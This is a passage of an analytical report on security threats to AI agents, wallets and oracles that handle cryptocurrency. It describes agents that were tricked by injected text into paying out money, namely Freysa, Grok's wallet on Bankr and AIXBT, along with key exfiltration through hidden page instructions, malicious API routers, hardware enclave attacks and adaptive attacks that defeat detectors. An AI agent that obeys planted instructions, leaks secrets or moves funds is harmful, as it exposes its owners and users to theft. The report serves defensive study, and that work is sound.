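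### Secrets the model can see

A model can leak any secret in its context. A developer might put an API key in a wallet agent's instructions so that the agent can look up prices, or the agent might open a settings file that contains a key.

Suppose the wallet agent that judges the freelancer's guide has such a key. The freelancer has hidden an instruction on the page to load an image from the freelancer's website and add the key to the end of the image's address. If the agent obeys, the website's log records the full address, including the key, so the freelancer can get the key without seeing the agent's reply.

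A model restricted to answering yes or no can still leak a key, but more slowly. A signing key typically has 256 bits. If the judge had the key in its context, the freelancer could submit 256 notes, each telling the model to answer yes only if a different bit is 1. A model that misread one bit in a hundred would get the whole key right only 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8 percent, of the time, but the freelancer could reduce these errors by repeating each question and taking the most common answer. Most GenLayer contracts avoid this problem because their prompts are already public, so it mainly concerns wallet agents and oracles with hidden instructions.

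Keeping the signing key out of the model's context, as ElizaOS did in the false-memory experiments, stops an attacker from copying the key and spending more after the owner has shut the agent down. It doesn't prevent the agent itself from making a bad payment.

### Routers between the agent and the model

Many developers reach models through an API router, a service that accepts requests in one format and forwards them to various AI companies. Routers can be cheaper than direct access, and they work in countries where a provider doesn't sell its models. The router decrypts each request before forwarding it, so its owner can read everything the agent sends and change everything the model returns. A request may pass through several routers, and the user usually knows only the first.

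In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) at the University of California measured how often routers abuse this position. They tested 28 paid routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify shops, and 400 free ones from public online communities. They opened an account on each router and connected a coding agent running in a sandbox, an isolated environment. The agent carried out every command that came back, and the team watched for unexpected changes and connections. Crosley (2026) explains the method in detail in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*.

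The team planted its own credentials in the traffic, including AWS keys and the private key of an Ethereum account with a small balance, so any use of one of the AWS keys meant that someone had copied it in transit.

| What happened | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router inserted malicious code into a command | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Someone used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 | 17 |
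| Someone took ether from the planted account | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The stolen ether was worth less than 50 dollars. These counts are probably too low, because a router's owner can copy a key and wait months before using it. Two of the free routers also hid their code injection in ways that a short test would have missed. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests, and the other injected code only when the agent ran commands without asking a person and the project used the programming languages Rust or Go.

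Paid routers look safer for credentials, but the team tested only 28. If paid routers stole AWS keys as often as free ones (4.25 percent), there would still be about a 30 percent chance of finding none that did so in a sample that size. The sample also came mostly from Chinese-language sellers and communities, so it is weak evidence about well-known services such as OpenRouter, which the team did not test.

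In a post quoted by Frances in Coinspeaker, Chaofan Shou, one of the paper's co-authors, mentions 26 malicious routers and a client who lost 500,000 dollars. The 26 is probably the sum of the 9 and the 17. The 500,000 dollar loss is not in the paper's abstract, and it is about ten thousand times larger than the theft the team measured.

An honest router can also expose its users if it buys access from a dishonest one or uses a stolen key. The team deliberately leaked an OpenAI key in forums and chat groups, and strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens. It also set up poorly secured routers as decoys. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026), the decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, and other people's routers then began sending real traffic through them. This traffic contained 99 credentials from 440 sessions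 of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking a person first.

The experiments used coding agents, but a wallet agent is exposed in the same way. A router's owner could steal any key in its traffic, or replace the recipient's address after the model has chosen the right one. If a GenLayer validator uses a router, the router's owner can also control the validator's vote by changing a no to a yes. If three of five validators used the same router, its owner could decide the case, even if all five models were different and none had been manipulated.

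A filter on the user's side helps against careless attackers. One tested filter blocked downloads from unlisted websites and installations of unlisted software. It stopped every attack in a set of artificial examples and wrongly blocked 1 percent of harmless commands. Attackers who knew about the filter got past it every time by hosting their code on an approved website.

AI companies could sign their models' responses so that users would notice any change, but Crosley reports that the team found no major provider doing this. Signatures also wouldn't stop a router from reading secrets. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes running the part of the router that handles users' text inside an enclave, where the router's owner can't see it, though users would then have to trust the enclave.

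### Software packages that steal keys

Agents and oracles use many third-party software packages. A package usually has the same permissions as the program that loads it, so a malicious one can read keys from memory or from settings files. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists several ways to get one installed, including hijacking a developer's account and publishing a package whose name looks like a popular one. A malicious router can cause a lookalike package to be installed by changing "requests" to "reqeusts" in an installation command.

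In December 2024, an attacker used a hijacked publishing account to release two versions of the Solana blockchain's JavaScript library that sent private keys to the attacker. These versions mainly endangered bots and other programs that handled private keys directly, as many wallet agents do.

A similar attack hit LiteLLM, a package that lets companies run their own router, in March 2026. The malicious code could read every request and response on affected systems. Liu and colleagues attribute the attack to dependency confusion, which makes an installer fetch a public package instead of a private one with the same name. Crosley instead traces it to a stolen publishing token, which the attackers got by compromising Trivy, a security scanner.

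LiteLLM also had a flaw that exposed keys without any malicious package. Any user with an account on a company's LiteLLM server could add a setting that redirected a request to a server of their choice, and LiteLLM sent the company's provider key with it. LiteLLM's check for forbidden settings missed some nested inside other fields. The developers released fixes on 9 August 2026 and published the details on 26 August. An oracle operator who runs LiteLLM to avoid untrusted routers therefore has to keep it up to date.

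Agents can also install "skills", which are instructions, sometimes with code, for new tasks. According to the survey, one malicious skill in a shared registry can reach every agent that installs skills automatically. A hash check confirms that a skill matches the published version, but not that its instructions are harmless.

### Enclaves and physical access

Enclaves are supposed to protect keys even from the owner of the machine. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and signs attestations with a secret key. Some blockchains use enclaves to process private data on strangers' computers. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeat these protections with cheap equipment.

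All three depend on the same weakness, which *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains for two of them. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted text. If an enclave stores either "yes" or "no" at a certain address, an observer who has seen the encrypted form of each can recognise them from then on without decrypting anything. Some of the researchers used this matching to work out secret keys piece by piece, while others exploited the weakness by redirecting memory addresses.

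| Attack | Equipment cost | Technology affected | Where the researchers showed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | About $1,000 | Intel SGX with older DDR4 memory | Phala, Secret, Crust and IntegriTEE |
| Battering RAM | Under $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV with DDR4 memory | Cloud server hardware |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | BuilderNet, Phala's dstack, Secret and Automata |

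WireTap and Battering RAM, whose costs The Hacker News (2025) gives, both require someone to open the server and place a small device between the memory and the motherboard. This is difficult in a guarded data centre but easy for people who run a server at home, and many blockchain networks let anyone join. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about 170,000 dollars.

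WireTap extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, SecurityWeek reports. Anyone with this key can make an ordinary computer look like a genuine enclave. The researchers used a forged attestation to join Secret's test network and received the secret seed that its nodes share. All of Secret's validators rely on one master key, so breaking into a single machine is enough to expose every contract's private data.

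TEE.fail has more direct consequences for AI oracles. Chuang and colleagues ran a chat interface for a language model outside any enclave and still passed the checks for Nvidia's protected graphics chips, partly by presenting another computer's attestation as their own. An oracle's operator could do the same to read private prompts or send false answers, and a contract that relied on the attestation would accept those answers.

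These were demonstrations, not thefts, and some used test networks or copies set up for research. But attackers don't always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret behind the attestation keys on AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

Intel replied to *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks are outside what its technology is meant to prevent. AMD took the same position and planned no updates, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at Ritual, whose blockchain uses enclaves. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it can't fix the memory encryption on existing processors with an update. An older Intel design for personal computers changed the encrypted text each time data was written, but *TEE Anchor* notes that Intel has discontinued it, partly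 because it was slow.

The Ritual engineer found that every network that published a response either already restricted who could run a machine or began doing so. Secret now lets machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud join without manual approval, while others need a place on an approved list or a vote. Secret, NEAR, Oasis and Nillion also joined Proof of Cloud, in which people confirm that a machine is in a particular provider's data centre. One reader objected that this amounts to trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon instead of the enclave. The engineer replied that these companies protect their servers from physical tampering, but accepted that a government could force them to hand over data.

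Adding machines can make a vote more reliable, but it makes a shared secret less safe. If each of 50 operators independently had a 1 percent chance of leaking a shared master key, the chance of a leak would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. Even an unbroken enclave may reveal information through its pattern of storage accesses, which Softstack, a blockchain company, notes can show who received a payment.

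### What better key handling would have changed

Operators should keep secrets out of prompts, tool outputs and anything else that goes to the model. If the agents in the router study had done this, the routers would have had no AWS or Ethereum keys to copy. The nine routers that injected code could still have searched the agent's machine for keys, so the signing key should be kept in a separate program on another machine. The agent would ask that program to sign each payment. An attacker could still persuade the agent to request a bad payment, so operators also need the spending limits and allowlists discussed under defences.

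API keys should expire quickly and allow only what the task needs. A limit of one million tokens would have cut the use of the leaked OpenAI key by 99 percent. Short expiry makes a key useless to a thief who waits, but not to one who uses it within seconds. An ordinary Ethereum signing key never expires. Algithami describes programmable wallets, which separate permission to spend from ownership of the main key, so an owner can give an agent a temporary key with limited powers.

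Threshold signing splits a key into shares and requires a minimum number of them to sign, so no single machine holds a key that a thief could steal. In a simplified example, the secret is 7 and the line is y = 7 + 5x. Three machines get the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 12, 17 and 22. The first two machines can together calculate that the line rises by 5 at each step, so its value at x = 0, the secret, is 12 − 5 = 7. One machine alone can't calculate it. Real systems use much larger numbers and can produce a signature without reassembling the key.

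If each share has a 10 percent chance of leaking independently, the chance that at least two of three leak is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 percent. The router that took the ether would have needed a second share, and splitting Secret's master key would have forced an attacker to break into several machines. But the Ritual engineer warns that computing on split secrets slows a network down. The shares also don't leak independently if every machine installs the same malicious package. Extra signers add little protection if they approve every request automatically.

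Rotation means replacing keys regularly and after any suspected leak. A LiteLLM operator can replace an exposed provider key in minutes. An ordinary Ethereum account's address comes from its key, so replacing the key means moving the money to a new account. The escrow contract must then accept the new account's signature, which is impossible if the contract's developer fixed the old address permanently. If someone copied Secret's master key, rotation would protect future data, but the thief could still decrypt whatever the old key protected.

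Operators can record the hash of a software package version they trust and install only that version. This would have kept the malicious LiteLLM release off their machines in March, unless they had chosen that release. It would also have delayed the August fix until someone approved the update.

Enclaves are still useful as one layer among several. An operator could keep each share of a signing key in an enclave at a different company's data centre, on processors from different manufacturers, so that breaking one enclave would yield only one share. An AI oracle whose inputs are not private could combine an enclave with exact re-execution, which would expose a false answer even if it came with a forged attestation.

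## Incidents in which AI components released funds

Several AI agents have sent money to people who should not have received it. The evidence supports calling only some of these cases prompt injection, though press reports and incident databases often use that label. The distinction matters because a model that resists hostile text does not protect against a stolen login. Every case whose setup is known involved a wallet agent or an ordinary company wallet, not a contract that calls a model.

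### Freysa, an agent that people paid to deceive

The best-documented case was a game that began on 22 November 2024, when the developers of an agent named Freysa gave it control of a pot of ether and invited the public to persuade it to hand the money over. Freysa's instructions included the sentence "If you decide to send the money, then you will fail". Players paid for each message, most of the fee went into the pot, and the first to succeed would win it all. In *0xfreysa/agent*, the programmer Simon Willison describes the game as effectively a prompt injection challenge with a financial incentive.

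Freysa could release the money by calling a function named approveTransfer. A model calls a function by writing its name, and ordinary code then runs the function. This one sent the pot to whoever had written the latest message. The model's only information about the function's purpose was the text in its context, which players could add to.

Most players tried to argue Freysa out of the rule. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), some posed as security auditors, and one told Freysa that approving the transfer would create mutual trust and understanding. The winner, known as p0pular.eth, instead misdescribed what the approveTransfer function did. The winning message, the 482nd of the game, opened with a line that looked like the start of a new session and told the model to reply only with a function call. It then said that approveTransfer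 was for incoming money and rejectTransfer was for outgoing money, and ended by offering to donate $100.

Freysa approved a donation that didn't exist, and the code sent the player the whole balance of 13.19 ether, about 47,000 dollars, The Decoder reported. The trick worked because redefining the function let the model release the money without appearing to break its rule. The escrow's judge has no function to redefine, but a freelancer could try to redefine its answer, for instance by adding a line to the page saying that "yes" on this form means "send back for revision".

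The model failed, and so did the code around it, which didn't check whether any money was coming in. Accounts of the case differ only on small points, because anyone could inspect the prompt and the source code. The Block puts the prize at 47,316.05 dollars and Willison at around 45,000. The Decoder reported that the fee eventually reached 4,500 dollars, but that was its upper limit, which would have taken nearly 800 messages to reach.

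### What an attempt was worth

The fee started at 10 dollars and rose by 0.78 percent with each message, so message number n cost

10 × 1.0078ⁿ⁻¹ dollars.

The formula gives a price of about 420 dollars for the 482nd message. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, an article on the first three games, gives the final price as 449.22 dollars, and Willison gives 444.36. The formula's result is probably lower because players paid in ether, whose dollar price changes.

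On average, a message pays for itself if the chance of success times the prize is more than the fee. With The Block's figures, the break-even chance at the end was

449.22 / 47,316.05 = 0.0095,

or a little over 0.9 percent. A player who expected to win once in a hundred tries would have made a small profit on average. The real threshold was slightly lower still, because the last person to write would have received a share of the pot if time had run out with no winner.

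The exponentially growing fee was a weaker deterrent than it looks because 70 percent of each fee went into the prize. By the formula, 482 messages cost about 53,000 dollars in total, which added about 37,000 to the pot. The fee and the pot then grow at nearly the same rate, so the chance of success a player needs to break even levels off near 0.0078/0.7, or 1.1 percent, instead of rising with the fee. Rising fees could deter players who were short of cash or guessing at random, but they could not make a good attack unprofitable.

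Only one message in 482 succeeded (0.2 percent), so most players lost money. That figure is a poor estimate of how easily Freysa could be fooled, because players could read earlier failures before writing their own messages. They also had the prompt and code, so they could test ideas on a private copy for very little money, and nobody counted those tests.

The escrow has no entry fee of this kind. If a resubmission costs the freelancer ten cents in transaction fees and 1,000 dollars is at stake, an attempt is profitable on average when its chance of success is above 0.01 percent. On the agent benchmark described earlier, 0.2 percent of single attempts succeeded even against Claude Opus 5, twenty times that threshold, though the tasks there were different.

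### Two more rounds, two more winners

Players also won the next two games. In Act II, the developers capped the fee at $20 because the high prices had scared people off, and someone won $12,920.08 with an approach similar to the first winner's. At the maximum fee, an attempt at that prize needed about a 0.15 percent chance of success to break even.

Act III had a prize of $20,843.04. The developers initially kept the prompt secret and revealed it gradually over seven days. To win, a player had to get Freysa to say "I love you" within a five-message conversation, and one player did. Act III resembles the escrow more than the first game does, because the payout depended on an ordinary sentence rather than on a function the model was instructed never to call, and neither a declaration of love nor a "yes" about a product guide is an obvious security breach.

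The three prizes totaled about $81,000. Freysa's answers in an email interview with The Block, which the developers arranged, included a prediction that it would naturally become more resistant to manipulation. It had lost all three games by then. However, it ran on a 2024 model, and current models would probably be harder to beat with the same messages.

### How Grok's translation became a payment order

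The next incident, which was not part of a game, involved Bankr, a service whose AI agent trades cryptocurrency on plain-language instructions, including public posts on X. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. Grok, xAI's chatbot, has an X account, so it had a Bankr wallet too.

The connection between Grok and Bankr began as a joke on 7 March 2025, when a user asked Grok to suggest a name for a token and then launched the result, DRB, through Bankr. Bankless reports that DRB reached a market value of $38 million within three days, and that users launched more than 16 other tokens from Grok's suggestions. By May 2026, Grok's wallet held billions of DRB tokens.

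CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) reconstructs the 4 May attack. The attacker posted a message to Grok in Morse code, apparently with extra clutter in the formatting. Grok translated it into English and published the translation as a reply, which tagged Bankr's bot and contained an instruction to send 3 billion DRB to a specified address. The bot processed the reply as a payment order from the account that controlled the wallet and sent the tokens over Base, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum.

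CryptoSlate valued the tokens at 155,000 to 200,000 dollars. *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, gives the lower figure as 150,000 dollars.

The failure was in Bankr's rule about whose words count as an order, and the attacker exploited it without stealing a key or breaking into an account. Grok produced an ordinary translation, with no indication that it would act as a payment. The rule is reasonable for human users, who seldom post payment instructions dictated by a stranger, but chatbots routinely post text that strangers dictate.

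Bankr's developer, who uses the name 0xDeployer, explained that an earlier version of the agent ignored all replies from Grok to stop one language model from passing an injection to another. The team left this block out when it rewrote the agent, a common kind of software mistake and the immediate cause of the incident. Bankr has since put a stronger block on Grok's account.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026), the recipient reportedly sold the tokens soon after the transfer. But 0xDeployer announced that 80 percent of the funds had been returned and that DRB holders would discuss what to do about the rest. The remaining 20 percent was worth between $30,000 and $40,000 at the reported prices, and some reports described it as an informal reward for finding the flaw. The recovery depended on the recipient's cooperation because neither Bankr nor the network could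 reverse the payment.

The evidence for this case is good but incomplete. The payment is on a public blockchain, Bankr's bot announced it, and the developer explained the missing block. However, the Morse code post has disappeared, so its wording is known only second-hand. The AI Incident Database had collected only two articles, and its account qualifies almost every step with "reportedly". Nobody seems to have shown that the Morse code was necessary. It would have helped if Grok refused to repeat payment orders written in plain English, but otherwise the attacker could have asked it to repeat a plain English sentence.

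A similar chain could form around a smart contract. An AI oracle might publish a written explanation with its yes-or-no answer, and a wallet agent might read that explanation before making a trade. Anyone who could influence the explanation's wording might then gain access to the agent's money, even if the oracle's answer was correct.

### Where the membership token came from

Bankr gave extra powers to wallets that held its Club Membership NFT, a unique token that works like a membership card. Grok's wallet held one at the time of the transfer. According to CryptoSlate, the attacker noticed that it was already there, but according to the AI Incident Database, the attacker reportedly sent it. An article on crypto exchange MEXC's site also describes the NFT as a gift from the attacker, and adds that the wallet had only a limited ability to make transfers without it.

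This disagreement affects how many flaws contributed to the loss. If the NFT was already in the wallet, the missing block on Grok's replies is enough to explain the loss. If the attacker sent it, Bankr had a second flaw, because a stranger could give someone else's wallet more powers without the owner's consent. The blockchain should show when the NFT arrived and from which address, which would settle most of the question, although an address alone doesn't identify a person.

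An earlier attack of the same kind may have occurred. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) mentions that someone had reportedly tricked Grok earlier in the year into telling Bankr to launch a token, and then moved funds from it into their own wallet. The article gives no sum. It could be describing a separate exploit that should have alerted Bankr to the problem, or giving a garbled account of the 4 May transfer.

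### Fourteen Bankr wallets and a doubtful explanation

On 19 May 2026, about two weeks after the Grok transfer, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* reports that the company had already halted transactions as a precaution after hearing of compromised wallets. Bankr promised to repay everything the attacker had taken.

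The size of the loss is uncertain. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) puts it at 170,000 dollars or more. Some users reported losing as much as 150,000 dollars from one wallet. Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, identified three addresses linked to the attacker that held a total of 440,000 dollars, but some of that money may have come from other victims.

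Both Bitcoinist and The Merkle present the breach as another injection through Grok and cite Yu. Yu's own post, which The Merkle reproduces, is more cautious. It quotes a reply by @bankrbot, which called the breach a "social engineering exploit targeting the trust layer between automated agents", and adds that the attack seems to have targeted Grok and Bankrbot. The company posts announcements from the @bankrbot account, but its AI agent also uses the account to answer users. The explanation the press repeated may therefore be a language model's guess about a breach of its own company, made two weeks after a widely reported incident that would have suggested the same answer.

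The Merkle also describes hidden instructions in Morse code, a detail that matches the transfer of 4 May and may have been carried over from that incident by mistake.

The earlier method, a command in a reply from Grok, doesn't easily explain the later breach of 14 Bankr wallets. Each X account controls only its own Bankr wallet, so Grok's reply could spend only the money in Grok's wallet. To empty 14 wallets, an attacker would have needed to make 14 accounts issue commands, or to find another flaw that let one account spend from another's wallet. Bankr had also just blocked Grok's account. Another kind of injection is still possible, but nobody has published the text of one.

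Leaked private keys would explain some of the facts better. One victim was the entrepreneur Austen Allred, whose wallet belonged to a project called Kelly Claude. The thief took its ether and left its other tokens. Allred saw no sign that anyone else had logged in to the Bankr account, which suggests that the attacker got the private keys some other way. Bankr told victims to abandon their wallets, create new ones with a fresh recovery phrase on a clean device, and check their computers and phones for malware. A new recovery phrase protects people whose old one has leaked, but it doesn't stop an agent from acting on an unauthorized person's instructions. The advice is only weak evidence of a key leak, though, because a company that didn't yet know the cause would sensibly give the same advice.

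A third possibility is that a thief copied session keys, which are temporary permissions to sign. Bankr's agent signs transactions for its users, so the company's systems must have some way to use their keys. If they relied on session keys, a stolen batch could have let the thief empty several wallets without logging in as anyone, learning a recovery phrase or sending the model a message. That would fit both the number of victims and Allred's experience, but there is no direct evidence for it.

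Bankr does not appear to have published a final account of the cause. The reports establish that someone got into 14 wallets and that Bankr accepted responsibility for the losses, but not that anyone deceived a model.

### AIXBT and Step Finance as tests of labelling

AIXBT is an AI agent that comments on the cryptocurrency market. At 2 a.m. UTC on 18 March 2025, someone got into its operators' control dashboard and queued two prompts telling the agent to send money. It sent 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200. These details come from the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, whose title attributes the loss to "alleged fraudulent prompts". The OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) also attributes the transfer to malicious prompts, in a summary that the OECD labels as AI-generated.

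The attacker who took ETH from the AI crypto bot AIXBT used malicious prompts, but had first gained unauthorised access to the bot's dashboard, according to its maintainer, known as 0rxbt, as reported in The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025). The prompts therefore arrived through the operators' own channel, and an agent is supposed to follow its operators. The team responded by moving its keys and pausing the dashboard.

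Step Finance, a company that built financial tools on the Solana blockchain, lost about $40 million to theft in January 2026. Some writers have also counted this as a failure of AI agents, but the company said attackers had compromised its executives' devices. If so, the attackers already had the access they needed, and it made little difference whether any trading software they could reach with it used a language model.

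A useful test is whether the funds would have stayed in place if the model had been immune to prompt injection and everything else had been the same.

| Case | Where the order came from | Would an immune model have kept the money? |
|---|---|---|
| Freysa | A player in the public chat | Yes |
| Grok and Bankr, 4 May | Grok's X account, repeating a stranger's text | Only if it could tell that Grok was repeating someone else |
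| 14 Bankr wallets | Unknown | Unknown |
| AIXBT | The operators' dashboard, after a break-in | No |
| Step Finance | Compromised executives' devices, by the company's account | No |

Any total for "AI agent losses" depends heavily on which incidents are given that label. Step Finance lost dozens of times as much as the other cases combined, so a total that includes it mostly reflects the security of executives' laptops and phones. Without it, the total is well under a million dollars at the lower estimates, and part of that was paid out under rules that Freysa's players had agreed to.

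### Losses that nobody counts

These case reports are not enough to calculate incident rates. Freysa is the only case with a known number of attempts, and that number excludes private rehearsals. Nobody has published how many orders Bankr's agent carries out on a normal day, or how many strangers tried to trick it before one succeeded. Bankr's two incidents in a month could therefore be due to unusual carelessness or unusual popularity.

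Reported cases are also a biased sample. Bankr's agent and AIXBT operate in public, and people quickly noticed when money went missing. If a private trading agent reads a doctored web page and buys a worthless token, its owner may blame the loss on a bad trade. The blockchain will show a validly signed payment, but the text that caused the payment may never have been public or, like the Morse code post, may have disappeared.

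There appears to be no recorded loss from a network whose contracts call language models. This is unsurprising for GenLayer, whose test networks hold nothing worth stealing. Delphi handles real money, but there appears to be no documented theft through planted text there either. Such a theft would be hard to spot because a wrong settlement caused by an attack looks much like one caused by a model's mistake.

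A contract's clean record is stronger evidence of security if many people have attacked it. If 300 independent attacks all failed, a success rate of 1 percent or more is unlikely, because at 1 percent the chance of 300 failures in a row is about 5 percent (0.99³⁰⁰). Without serious attacks, a clean record sets no upper limit on the success rate. Neither GenLayer nor Delphi appears to have published a count of serious attempts.

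## Defences and how they have performed in tests

A developer can make the model harder to fool or limit the damage it can do once fooled. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly on agents that browse, use tools or hold a wallet, and rarely on contracts that call a model. Defences that make the model harder to fool tend to do well against a fixed list of attacks but badly against an attacker who studies the defence. Limits enforced in ordinary code hold up better, but they still allow any mistake that falls within them.

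### Accepting less text

The simplest defence is to limit how much text an attacker can write. GenLayer advises developers to build prompts inside the contract's code and keep users' free text to a minimum. An insurance contract could accept only a date and a city from a list, which leaves nowhere to put an instruction. In the escrow, the developer can drop the freelancer's note, since the model doesn't need it to judge the guide. But the model does have to read the guide, and its 1,500 words leave plenty of room for an injection. GenLayer publishes no test results for this advice.

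### Separating instructions from data

If the model has to read outside text, the developer can try to mark which words are instructions. One method, Spotlighting, uses delimiters to show the model which text to trust. Another, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested these methods against adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Their program wrote injections, measured how well each worked, kept the best and asked a language model to vary them. Fixed attacks on agents had succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against Spotlighting and sandwiching, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to keep data and instructions apart, the success rate rose from 2 percent with fixed attacks to 96 percent with the adaptive one. Many of the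 successful injections presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task, so repeating the user's request didn't help.

CaMeL enforces a stricter separation through the program around the model. A model writes a plan, and an interpreter carries it out under fixed rules. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested this design on 40 office tasks with planted instructions. With GPT-4o mini, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 45 to 5 percent, but it also cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 70 to 32.5 percent. With PromptArmor, another defence, 12.5 percent of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 75 percent of tasks. Five percent of 40 tasks is only two attacks, so small differences between the defences mean little.

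This kind of separation would add little to the escrow on GenLayer, because the contract's deterministic code already fixes the plan. The freelancer attacks the model's yes-or-no answer, which is the only model output the plan uses.

### Detectors and their false alarms

An injection detector is usually a small model that reads outside text first and blocks anything that looks like an attack. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen detectors, setting each one's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless texts. One of them, PIGuard, caught 95.1 percent of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but its training data had included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It caught 2.1 percent on AgentDojo, which simulates an agent's work with tools such as email and banking.

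The best detector for agents, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2 percent of AgentDojo's injections and all of those in a second agent benchmark, but only 37.7 percent of BIPIA's. The BIPIA result may better indicate how well the detector would protect the escrow, because some of BIPIA's attacks change how a model answers a question about a document, whereas AgentDojo's are all designed to make an agent do something.

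Detectors also raise false alarms. At its normal setting, PIGuard flagged the harmless message "Password updated." and would have stopped 59.8 percent of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. Product guides are full of commands to the reader, such as "hold the power button for five seconds", and nobody appears to have measured how often detectors flag such text. If attacks are rare, even a good detector can stop more honest people than attackers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 submissions contain an injection. A detector that catches 82 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will stop 82 attackers and 99 honest freelancers.

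Liu used fixed attacks, so those detection rates are upper limits. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against three well-known detectors and 71 percent of the time against PIGuard.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, found much the same with agents that browse websites. Their pop-ups asked the agent to sign in or prove it was human, and the button led to an attacker's page or a download. With up to ten rounds of feedback from each defence, the attacks succeeded about 92 percent of the time on average. That average overstates the effect of adaptation, because the agent ran on a small model and about 90 percent of the pop-ups succeeded with no defence at all. The effect is clearer with SnapGuard, a detector that reads screenshots. Against one type of agent using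 it, fixed attacks succeeded 15.9 percent of the time and adaptive ones 80.6 percent.

The team also retrained a detector on the benchmark's own attack pages. Fixed attacks then failed every time, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1 percent to 38.9 percent for one type of agent and 76.7 percent for the other.

### Greyboxing

GenLayer's own defence against injection is greyboxing, in which each validator alters a prompt before its model reads it. GenLayer names three techniques. Paraphrasing rewrites the text in other words. Retokenising splits the same words into different tokens, which can break an attack that relies on an exact sequence. A perplexity check rejects text that a language model finds improbable. If the model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is

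exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

If every token in a text had a probability of 1/20, the text would have a perplexity of 20. A string of random characters scores far higher, so checking perplexity can catch attacks made of gibberish.

GenLayer wants every validator to set these filters differently, so that a text that gets past one validator's filters may be blocked by another's. This could make the models' errors less alike, which is necessary for a vote among validators to work.

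The software does less than this description suggests. According to GenLayer's *Greyboxing Documentation*, the built-in text filters remove invisible characters, tidy up spaces and convert unusual versions of letters to standard ones, but don't paraphrase or check perplexity. Each validator's operator has to script any further filters, because attackers could study a ready-made set. The freelancer's white-on-white sentence consists of ordinary letters and spaces, so the built-in filters would leave it unchanged.

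GenLayer's *Announcing Testnet Bradbury*, from January 2026, claims that filters can make universal injections, which fool every model, "exponentially more difficult". It gives no measurements and lists the benchmarks that could supply them as future work. The greyboxing scripts that apply these filters also let operators send routine contracts to smaller, cheaper models, so an operator might save money but end up with a model that is easier to fool.

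Tests of similar filters elsewhere are discouraging. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) planted hostile documents in systems that search a collection before answering. A perplexity check scored 0.548 at telling them from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *MemPoison* (2026) tried such a check on text an agent was about to store in memory. A setting strict enough to stop well-written attacks also made the agent noticeably less useful. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports that adapted versions of its attack reliably got past the defences tested.

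Paraphrasing the user's question barely helped in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*. This is weak evidence about greyboxing, which would paraphrase the hostile text instead. A faithful paraphrase of "this work has already passed review" would still contain the false claim, though paraphrasing might stop an attack that depends on exact wording. Paraphrasing is also a poor fit for the escrow, because a judge that reads a rewritten guide can't assess the freelancer's spelling or style.

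### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that developers should stop relying on the model for security. The paper, by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and two security groups, compares the model to a program running on an operating system. The operating system is designed on the assumption that any program might be malicious, so it checks each request to open a file or use the network. The paper recommends that a small piece of trusted code likewise check every action an agent requests against explicit rules that outside text cannot change.

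One argument for fixed rules is that persistent attackers have kept breaking model-based defences, first in image recognition and now in language models. Even a better model could misjudge what the user has authorised, because instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, and it could behave differently when someone changes its input slightly. A fixed rule gives the same result however the attacker words the request.

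The paper takes five principles from older computer security:

- Give each component only the permissions its task needs.
- Protect the checking code from tampering.
- Check every request, with no way around.
- Control where sensitive information can go.
- Expect people to make mistakes when they approve requests or write rules.

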